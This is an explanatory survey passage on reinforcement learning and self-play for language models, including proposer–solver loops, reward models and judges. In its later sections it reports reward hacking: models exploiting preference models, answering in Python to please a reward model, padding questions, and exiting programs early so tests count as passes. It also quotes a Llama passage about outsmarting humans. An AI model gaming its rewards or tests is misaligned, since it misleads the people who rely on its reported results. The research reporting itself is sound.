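- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training raised success on the first attempt from 58.0% to 61.3%, and success within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, but the second increase also shows that training doesn't always narrow what a model can solve.
- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of activity linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. A new internal pattern does not necessarily mean that the model can solve new problems.
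- *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes the question as still under debate. It reports that hard problems add little to the average score but do the most to expand what a model can solve.

In these experiments, most of the gain came from greater reliability, and any new ability was small or uncertain. The models were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base, and Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero itself.

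Greater reliability can still make a very large difference. Suppose a solution needs 100 correct steps in a row, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, or practically never. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model solves the problem 37% of the time, even though every step was already within the base model's ability. The 2026 proofs are therefore compatible with the view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out and combines what pretraining provides.

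If the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, developers will eventually need a better base model, but people may not have to write all the text for it. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers did expand the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek found that a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on R1's answers, compared with 47.0% after reinforcement learning instead. R1 was much larger than the model trained on its answers, so this result doesn't show that a model can raise its own limit.

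### Tasks without checkable answers

Practice in one checkable subject can help in another. Physics made up at most about 1% of the training questions for nearly all of Yang's models, but all 16 that had started with enough space to finish their answers became more reliable in physics, by about three percentage points on average. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model on records from programs similar to MuZero that had learned board games by self-play. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

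DeepSeek's results suggest much less transfer to open-ended tasks. The table compares R1-Zero with its base model, with R1 and with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model the company had built on the same base. Another language model judged the answers on the last two tests.

| Test | Base model | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 20.1% | 30.3% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
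| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 58.6% | 46.6% | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Not reported | 24.7% | 70.0% | 87.6% |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | Not reported | 53.6% | 85.5% | 92.3% |

The gain on obscure facts probably came from better use of what the base model already knew, because practice in mathematics and code would not teach it many such facts. R1-Zero's low scores on open-ended requests don't show that the training did harm, since there is no base-model score to compare them with and the judge may have marked down answers that mixed languages.

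R1's development provides a cleaner comparison. One round of reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning tasks, raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%, but AlpacaEval rose only from 50% to 56% and Arena-Hard fell from 77% to 73%. A later round added scores from a model of human preferences, and AlpacaEval rose from 62% to 88% and Arena-Hard from 76% to 92%. The preference model was trained on DeepSeek-V3's judgments, collected using Arena-Hard's own instructions to judges, so part of the improvement may reflect training to satisfy that kind of judge. DeepSeek used the preference model's scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer encouraged R1 to exploit them.

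These results come from one family of models in early 2025, and larger training runs may transfer better. But the results give little reason to expect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone will make a model good at writing or giving advice.

### AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero

R1-Zero is much closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero, because AlphaGo learned to predict human moves before it improved by playing against itself. The two also seem to share a side effect. Reinforcement learning made AlphaGo's move network stronger but apparently less varied in the moves it chose, much as it did with the answers of the models Yue studied.

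R1-Zero shows that a good base model can improve greatly at tasks whose answers can be checked, without human examples of reasoning. It is not evidence that a language model could start without human text. R1-Zero also relied on people for tens of thousands of questions with known answers. AlphaGo didn't need a set of questions, because every game of Go starts from the same empty board.

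## Absolute Zero and its successors: models that set their own problems

Self-play gave AlphaZero an endless supply of tasks at the right difficulty. Researchers have tried to reproduce this for language models by using two roles. A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and the proposer earns a reward for problems the solver gets right only some of the time. If both roles improve together, a model could keep practising after it had worked through every problem people have written.

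### Problems made of programs

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to play both roles, with the programming language Python as the verifier. Each problem starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list, so that it turns [3, 9, 4] into 4. It can give rise to three kinds of task:

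| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 9, 4] | The output, 4 | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and the output 4 | Any input that gives 4, such as [4, 7] | Runs the program on that input |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Runs it on inputs the solver has not seen |

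As proposer, a model can set problems that it can't solve, because Python computes the answers. For example, it could write a program that multiplies any two numbers greater than 1 and choose two large primes as the input. Recovering the primes from their product might be far beyond the model, but Python can check a suggested answer almost instantly.

Python also screens the problems, discarding programs that crash, use certain packages that could harm the computer, or give different outputs when run twice on the same input. Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. From then on, the proposer received a few of its earlier problems each time and had to write something different.

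### The proposer's reward

The solver attempts each new problem several times. If a fraction p of its attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is

reward = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise

A problem earns nothing if the solver never gets it right (p = 0), since it may be impossible, or always gets it right (p = 1), since the solver has little left to learn from it. The highest rewards go to problems that the solver rarely gets right. A problem it solves half the time earns 0.5, and one it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

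With so few attempts, luck matters too. If the solver's true chance of success is q and it makes eight attempts, the average reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

The second term removes the cases where every attempt fails. The average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when q is 26%, so the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about one time in four. In self-play at Go, by contrast, each copy wins about half the time.

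### How well Absolute Zero worked

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and compared them with models of the same size trained on human questions. The programming score is an average over three tests, the mathematics score is an average over six, and the last column is the mean of the two.

| Training | Starting model | Human questions | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
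|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| None | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder (rule-based) | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The best Absolute Zero model beat the best model trained on human questions by 1.8 points, the result Zhao and colleagues emphasise, but the two started from different models. When both started from Qwen2.5-7B, the one trained on 57,000 human questions finished 1.8 points ahead. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7, almost the same as Absolute Zero. These results suggest that problems written by a model can be about as useful as human ones, not that they are better.

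The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because Absolute Zero trained models only on programs. It raised the Coder model's mathematics score by 15.2 points, while models trained on programming problems set by people gained less than one point on average. The dispute over whether R1-Zero's gains are new ability or greater reliability also applies here.

Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a Coder model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. Llama 3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2. The Llama model occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method reduces the need for people to write tasks but still requires human oversight.

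The adapting proposer, which corresponds to AlphaZero's improving opponent, mattered less than expected. When the team trained only the solver and relied on instructions to guide the proposer, the Qwen2.5-7B model still reached 45.4, four fifths of the full gain. Showing the proposer its earlier problems mattered more, and without them the score was 43.8. In this experiment, variety in the problems seems to have mattered more than precise control of their difficulty.

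### Majority vote instead of Python

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. R-Zero, also from 2025, replaces Python with a vote. The solver answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. This works for any question with a short answer, including in physics or economics, but it offers no obvious way to score an essay. R-Zero also uses two separate copies of the starting model, one to set the questions and one to solve them.

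Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the R-Zero proposer's reward as

reward = 1 − 2·|p − ½| − a penalty for repetition

Here p is the fraction of answers that agree with the majority. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when half of them agree and 0 when they all do.

When Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves, it raised the average score on nine tests from 41.9 to 48.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.9 to 53.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model. They list Absolute Zero at 46.9 and 52.8, using another team's figures. Nearly a third of the smaller model's gain came from GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, on which it rose from 72.6 to 90.6. The same model gained less than one point on competition problems from the AMC.

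Majority voting favors the solver's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the solver answers it nine times. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If that chance falls to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and training usually rewards the wrong answer. The solver then gives that answer more often, which makes the next vote even more likely to select it.

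R-Zero's reward makes this problem worse because it favours questions on which the solver's answers disagree, where the majority answer is least reliable. As the questions get harder, their labels should get less accurate. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because Python computes the output correctly however hard it is to predict.

### Language models that play games

Games are another source of reliable outcome signals. SPIRAL trains a language model by having it play both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker, and a simple negotiation over resources. The rules determine the winner, and the opponent improves with the player, as in AlphaZero. The aim is to improve the model's reasoning on tasks other than these games.

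Three games soon become too few, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had a language model invent more. They kept the parts of the program that hand out rewards and hide information fixed, and let the model write only the rules. A second model then wrote its own program from the same description of the game. If the two programs ever gave different results, they rejected the game. This produced 26 new games. Changes to rules, board sizes and notation gave 336 variants, including variants of SPIRAL's games.

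In GameSmith, the model first imitates a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing the games against itself, and then learns from its own self-play. For comparison, Li and colleagues applied the same two stages to SPIRAL's three games. The table shows average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

| Starting model | Before training | SPIRAL's games: after imitation | SPIRAL's games: after self-play | GameSmith: after imitation | GameSmith: after self-play |
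|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. On the smallest model, imitation added 17.0 points and self-play added 2.4. This is good evidence that games can help transfer useful reasoning from a larger model to a smaller one, but much weaker evidence that a model can improve itself by playing them. The larger model had also learned from human text, so its reasoning still depended on human data.

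Imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems raised the smallest model's score to 60.8, close to the 62.5 it reached with GameSmith's games. Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher with the ordinary problems than with the games.

With the amount of practice held constant, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised the score after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5. But in self-play on the larger collection using SPIRAL's learning method, scores usually peaked within 40 training steps and then fell well below where they had started. The model played most variants only a few times, so GameSmith's own method shared information between similar games, which gave better results.

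### How the loops stall

A Go program keeps meeting new positions because its opponent plays different moves within fixed rules. A model that sets its own problems also has to invent the tasks, and it tends to repeat familiar kinds. Yu and colleagues report that Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early and can get worse with more training. Zhao and colleagues found that their smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving on tasks similar to those they had trained on.

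R-Zero's questions quickly lost variety. Yu and colleagues measured how many different pairs of neighbouring words the questions contained, and this score fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later rose again, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long, and longer questions contain more different word pairs.

Yu and colleagues had a stronger model supply the answers, measured how often the original model got them wrong, and confirmed that the longer questions were also harder. The difficulty seems to have come mostly from length, with no sign that the questions needed deeper reasoning. The proposer was rewarded when the solver's answers disagreed with one another, and padding a question is an easy way to produce disagreement. The difficulty score was therefore a proxy reward, even though no human judged the questions.

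Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that self-play keeps improving a model only when the problems it generates add learnable information. By that standard, a proposer that rewrites the same few questions at greater length adds very little.

### Adding a little human text

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent the drift with a small amount of human data. Their method, R-Few, follows R-Zero but shows the proposer up to five human questions before it writes a new one. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, and skips those that are too easy or too hard. Training ran for ten rounds, each with five steps for the proposer and ten for the solver.

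The human questions came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. R-Few used 1% or 5% of them, and General-Reasoner, a conventionally trained model, used them all. SPICE, another self-play method, used no human questions. Its proposer wrote questions about documents, so the answers came from the text rather than from a vote.

| Method | Human questions | Average with 4 billion parameters | Average with 8 billion |
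|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | None, but human documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner with a twentieth of the human questions, but the smaller model still did clearly better with the full set. R-Few's questions stayed varied and about the same length throughout training. The human examples probably helped by showing the proposer what a sensible question looks like and by giving it new subjects.

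*Dr. Zero* (2026) takes a similar approach, training models to answer questions by looking up information with a search engine, while a proposer writes the questions. It reports matching or beating strong systems trained on human questions. Nobody prepared a set of questions for it, but the answers still depend on documents from outside the model.

*MM-Zero* (2026), by contrast, uses no outside material, even for questions about pictures. It adds a third role, a coder, which writes programs to draw the images the proposer describes. The method improved results on a wide range of visual tests, but a program that draws charts and diagrams can't supply photographs of things the model has never seen.

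### Practice worlds written by the model

The largest of these experiments is *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026), in which one model writes complete practice environments and then learns to act in them. Each environment is a small Python program that responds over several turns and contains the rules for scoring. One example is a puzzle in which the player probes a hidden object to work out its shape.

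Absolute Zero's reward has a blind spot. It gives nothing for a problem that the solver always fails, whether the problem is impossible or merely a little too hard. SPADE distinguishes these cases with a hint. The model writes a short piece of advice for each environment and tries the environment both with and without it:

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one puzzle the model scored 0 without the hint and 1 with it, for a regret of 1. In another, the hint raised its score from 0.30 to 0.65, for a regret of 0.35. Regret is zero when the model always succeeds, and also when it fails despite the hint. High regret therefore marks a task the model can do with the hint but hasn't yet learned to do unaided. The final reward combined regret with a bonus for environments where the model won between 40% and 60% of the time without help.

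Each time it designed an environment, the model read a human document from a collection of 15,000 on mathematics and science. It also had access to a memory of its earlier environments and how useful they had been. Training lasted 400 steps, with a new set of 24 environments every four steps.

SPADE raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3. The best alternative, training on a fixed collection of 400 human-designed environments, reached 53.0. SPADE's gain was larger for this model, at 8.1 points, than for the two smaller ones, at 5.2 and 5.7. But most of the 8.1-point gain came from four sets of logic and reasoning puzzles that resemble the practice games, where the average gain was about 13 points. On the other four tests, in competition mathematics, science and programming, the average gain was about 3 points.

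Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. They selected the best point in each training run by its test scores, which makes every version look somewhat better than it would in practice.

| Version of SPADE | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 58.3 |
| Without human documents | 53.5 |
| Without the memory | 53.2 |
| Environments written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
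| Starting model, untrained | 50.2 |
| Without the memory or any training for the designer role | 40.5 |

Removing the documents sharply reduced variety. By one measure, 100 environments from the full system were as varied as 68 entirely different ones, while 100 from the version without documents were only as varied as four. At one stage, that version produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Its scores peaked after about 110 steps and then declined.

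The last row of the table contrasts with Absolute Zero, where leaving the proposer untrained reduced performance only slightly. SPADE's test also removed the memory, so it doesn't show whether the training or the memory mattered more. Training the designer did change the environments, however. The share of physics puzzles that printed the formula the player needed fell from 25% early in training to 5% by the end, although the designer's instructions stayed the same.

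SPADE's documents are human data, but the model uses them as prompts for new tasks, not as answers to imitate. This takes little human effort, since a model can draw different environments from the same page and nobody has to write a solution. These results suggest that, so far, a proposer needs a steady supply of outside ideas even when a program can check every answer, though they don't show how long a fixed collection of documents would last.

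### Starting from random weights

Every loop described so far began with a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human text. A September 2026 experiment in self-play pretraining instead began with two networks, a generator and a learner, that both had random weights. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers can store text, pictures and sound as sequences of bytes.

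The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Each instruction is a single character, such as + to add one to a number or [ to begin a loop. Unlike in Python, every sequence of these characters runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops programs that take too long. Even random attempts therefore produce something the system can score, which restores one of AlphaZero's five conditions.

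The generator's reward depends on how much the learner is learning. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward for an output y is

reward = |∇L(y) · (θ_past − θ_now)|

L(y) is the learner's error in predicting y, and ∇L(y) describes how that error changes with each of the learner's parameters. θ_now is the current parameters, and θ_past is the parameters from halfway through the training so far. The product of ∇L(y) and the change in parameters between those two points estimates how much recent learning has changed the error on y. The estimate is close to zero for a string of zeros that the learner already predicts perfectly. It is also small for random bytes, because nothing the learner learns will help predict them. Like Absolute Zero's rule, this favours material that is neither trivial nor impossible to learn, but it doesn't need correct answers.

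Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), powers of a number, and quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million random programs.

They then tested the learner on real data it had never trained on. The scores below, in bits per byte, are for a learner with one million parameters. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to every possible byte scores 8.

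| Data | After self-play | After training on random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Program code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Audio | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The random bytes are a useful check, because no method should be able to predict them. On everything else, self-play did much better than random programs, which shows that the choice of programs mattered as well as their number. When the researchers reversed the reward, the learner did worse than chance.

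The learner also acquired some ability to pick up new tasks from examples. Given enough examples, it could reverse a string almost perfectly, and it learned to add two numbers without any change to its parameters.

### What the scaling fit measures

The error fell predictably as the researchers used more compute, C, following the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

E is the level at which the curve flattens, A is a constant, and b sets how quickly the error approaches E. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much compute removes about 25% of the gap above E, and halving the gap takes about 280 times as much compute. Published values of b for ordinary training on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, so self-play improved at least as steeply.

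Despite their similar slopes, the two curves can flatten out at very different levels of performance. The score of 5.34 on web text is poor. Predicting English from letter frequencies alone takes a little over four bits per letter, while large language models need less than one. This comparison is rough, since web text also contains capitals and punctuation, and those models use far more compute. Neither the comparison nor the slopes show the performance gap with ordinary pretraining at equal compute.

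The researchers explain the higher floor by dividing what a model learns into two kinds. Universal structure includes patterns such as repetition, nesting and counting, which appear in many kinds of data and which computation can generate. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world, such as the spelling of a word or the capital of France. Self-play can increase only the first kind, so it doesn't reduce the part of the error that comes from missing facts. The researchers therefore don't regard self-play as a replacement for natural data.

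Self-play may still reduce how much natural data a model needs. A model with 24.4 million parameters that started from self-play finished learning from audio after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end of training. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for self-play, which the researchers treat as spent once because the same starting point served for text, images and audio.

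A simpler method, without a generator that learns, can provide some of the same benefit. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained models on the output of random computations. These models also predicted real data better as they grew, and learned faster from it afterwards. In the September 2026 experiment, artificial text from randomly generated grammars prepared models better than self-play did for human text and code, but much worse for images, music and speech.

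All the self-play models had fewer than 25 million parameters, while the base model behind R1-Zero has 671 billion, about 27,000 times as many. The generator did keep improving during the experiment. Its later programs contained more learnable structure, as measured by epiplexity, and new learners trained on them predicted text, images and audio better than learners trained on earlier programs. R-Zero's proposer seems to lose this information gain. The researchers started from random weights to ensure that nothing came from human data, but they see no need to do so in practice. They did not test whether such a generator could still teach anything to a model that had already learned from most of the text people have written.

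## Open-ended writing and advice: rewards without a fixed test

The self-play loops for language models worked best when a computer could run a program and score the result. Much of what people ask chatbots to do can't be scored this way. Essays and business plans have no answer key, and two good doctors may give the same patient different advice. To train on such tasks by trial and error, developers need a substitute for the win in Go. They could use a judge that reads and rates each answer, or measure what happened after somebody acted on it.

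### How a model learns to judge

People can judge open-ended writing, but they are too slow to rate every answer a model produces in training. At two minutes each, a rater working 2,000 hours a year would need 88 years to read the 5.3 million answers from R1-Zero's training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human ratings and use them to train a reward model to predict how people would rate other answers.

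Raters usually compare two answers to the same request, because this is easier than giving marks. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores imply a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either. If one answer leads by one point, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is 73%, and with a lead of three points it is 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices more probable.

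The Chinese company Skywork AI makes a widely used family of reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators labelled a carefully chosen part and had to look up factual claims with a search engine. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and an automatic filter selected the rest.

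A cheaper kind of judge is an ordinary language model that scores answers by written criteria, such as one point for being clear and another for covering the whole question. Both kinds make many mistakes. The Skywork model with 3 billion parameters scored 69% on a test of real human preferences, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better of two answers to difficult problems only 60% of the time.

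### Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward model with the proposer and solver roles of Absolute Zero. One model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both roles. As Challenger it writes an instruction, and as Solver it writes several answers, which a Skywork reward model scores. The Solver learns from how the scores compare with one another, as R1-Zero did, and the Challenger gets a higher reward when the average score is low. Gibberish instructions would also lead to low scores, so a penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the Challenger from writing them.

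The instructions did become harder. After 500 steps, the Challenger generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver produced a tidy design but put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times.

Kuba and colleagues also had the original model mark each exchange against seven yes-or-no criteria and added the marks to both players' rewards. The criteria include whether the instruction is clear, whether the response covers the core of the question and whether the user will like its style. None is directly about whether the response is true.

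For the final test, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval. The researchers set the baseline win rate at one third, since a model should win, tie and lose equally often against itself. The model trained with Language Self-Play won 40.6% of comparisons. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%, and a further stage of self-play raised that to 43.1%. The later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports improvements in mathematics and coding.

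These results suggest that a model can train about as well on instructions it writes itself as on those from an existing collection. They don't show that it can learn without human judgement, because the same Skywork reward model scored the answers in both kinds of training. Kuba and colleagues accept that when answers can't be checked exactly, the quality of the reward model limits what the method can achieve.

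### G-Zero's hints

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to remove the judge. A Proposer writes a question and a short hint, and a Generator answers the question without seeing the hint. The program then measures how much less probable the Generator would have found its own answer if it had seen the hint:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)]

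Suppose the question asks for a marathon training plan, and the hint warns that runners get injured when they increase their distance too quickly. If the Generator's plan doubles the distance every week, the hint makes that plan much less probable, so δ is large. If the hint only advises the Generator to be clear, δ is close to zero. The Proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions.

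The Generator then answers again with the hint. Training makes the new answer more likely and the original less likely when the hint is absent, so that the Generator learns to do without it.

G-Zero's δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, but the change can be for the worse. A hint to reply in rhyming couplets would also make most answers less probable. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of G-Zero, but it is useful only if the hinted answers are nearly always better.

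The paper's two main gains come from different models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval but by only 0.2 on the 2025 AIME. Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 5.2 points on the AIME, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 8.9 to 8.5. Advice, writing and miscellaneous requests made up over 70% of the Qwen model's training pairs, yet its clearest gain was in mathematics. The first 100 training pairs produced more than 40% of that gain, which suggests that the hints mainly brought out reasoning habits the model already had.

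### J-Zero's changing judge

A fixed judge can stop being useful as the solver improves. Once all the solver's answers get similar scores, the scores no longer show which way to improve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore kept training the judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver. If the judge learned from its own verdicts, it would reinforce its own mistakes, so they made two kinds of training pair in which one answer ought to be better because of how it was produced:

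- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same question, because only the Solver has practised answering.
- An answer put together from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Leaving out ties, it preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 88% of cases in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of cases at first, so most of those early labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round onwards it preferred the assembled answer in most cases, eventually reaching 70% to 80%.

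Over ten rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on three open-ended tests rose from 9.6 to 20.8. With a frozen judge, it rose to 16.4, so most of the improvement did not depend on updating the judge. Chu and colleagues attribute the frozen version's early plateau to the judge's limited ability. However, the same model reached 19.6 with a smaller frozen judge (3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion). If the judge's ability had set the limit, the model should have scored lower with the smaller judge.

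| Method | Source of the reward | Starting model | Open-ended test | Before | After | Who graded the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | Fixed reward model and written criteria | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, against the starting model | 33.3 | 40.6 | GPT-4o |
| G-Zero | Effect of hints | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, against GPT-4-Turbo | 24.1 | 27.9 | Qwen3-235B |
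| G-Zero | Effect of hints | Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2.0, against GPT-4-Turbo | 8.9 | 8.5 | Qwen3-235B |
| J-Zero | Reward model that keeps training | Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2.0, against GPT-4-Turbo | 12.9 | 33.5 | Qwen3.6-27B |
| J-Zero | Reward model that keeps training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average of three tests | 17.0 | 17.3 | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B |

Language models graded all of these tests, and the choice of grader matters. Untrained Qwen3-8B-Base scored 8.9 in one paper and 12.9 in the other, on the same test against the same opponent. Other settings may also have differed, but this 4-point gap is larger than G-Zero's best gain on AlpacaEval.

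J-Zero's large gains are on base models, which had not yet been tuned to answer requests. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reply like a chatbot. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already do this, gained only 0.35 points. Creative writing also remained weak. On one set of creative prompts, the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.2% of the time, up from 0.9%. The researchers also used the test scores to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the results.

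Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as learning from "zero data", but its judge started as a Skywork model, so its initial standard for a good answer came from millions of comparisons that people had made or guided.

### Too much optimisation

A reward model is a proxy reward, and optimising against it has the same effect as training in an inaccurate driving simulator, since the process selects answers that the model overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this in 2022. They let a large reward model stand in for human opinion, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and used the small ones to choose the best of n answers. As n grew, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

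gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a gain of 1.0, the highest possible. Choosing the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3, and the gain falls to 0.75, even though the small reward model gives these answers higher scores. Larger reward models and more training comparisons allowed more optimisation before quality declined.

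The same thing happens in recent systems. When Kuba and colleagues used an older reward model, the Solver began answering most requests in Python, even when code was clearly no help. Its scores from that reward model rose, but its AlpacaEval results did not improve. DeepSeek kept R1's training on a preference model short for a similar reason. A model can also exploit exact tests if it can interfere with them. In 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that learned to make a program exit before the tests had finished, which the scoring software counted as a pass.

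Polished style often misleads a judge. Before further training, J-Zero's judge identified the better answer in 97% of pairs when it was also the more elaborate one, but in only 85% when it was the plainer one. Ten rounds of training raised the 85% to 90%, but the judge still made three times as many mistakes when the better answer was the plainer one.

Developers can fix each trick as they find it. G-Zero, for example, discards hinted answers that are more than 2.5 times as long as the originals. Fixing tricks one at a time resembles the attempts to repair KataGo, in which new attacks kept succeeding after each fix. It is also hard to tell whether a new reward model is better. Liu and colleagues found that once scores on the standard test rose above about 80, further gains did not reliably carry over to other tests.

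### When judging is easier than writing

A reasonable reply is that a judge does not need to be as capable as the writer. Most people can tell a gripping novel from a dull one, although few could write either. If recognising quality is easier than producing it, a model could use its own judgement to improve well beyond its present ability.

Judging works best when the material provided contains everything that matters. A judge can easily check whether a letter asks for the refund, whether a timetable puts two meetings in the same room, or whether a summary contradicts its source. Judging can also work when the judge has something the writer lacked, such as a search engine or a list of points from an expert.

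Answers are much harder to judge when their quality depends on something outside the text. A reader can see that advice about chest pain is clear and sympathetic, but may not be able to tell whether it will send someone with a heart attack to bed instead of to hospital. Difficult reasoning is also hard to judge, because the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find the error in a fluent answer. GPT-4o scored only 60% on such pairs. Current judges are far better, but the models they judge have also become much better at writing.

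Even a reliable judge can reward only the improvements it recognises. In a business plan or a course of treatment, the best new idea may look like a mistake until someone tries it.

### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Rich Sutton argue for a different kind of reward, mainly because they object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone knows its result. If the expert underrates a good strategy, training makes that strategy less likely. AlphaGo Zero was rewarded according to the final count of the board, so it came to prefer unfamiliar variations that won, even though professionals grading its moves might have marked them down.

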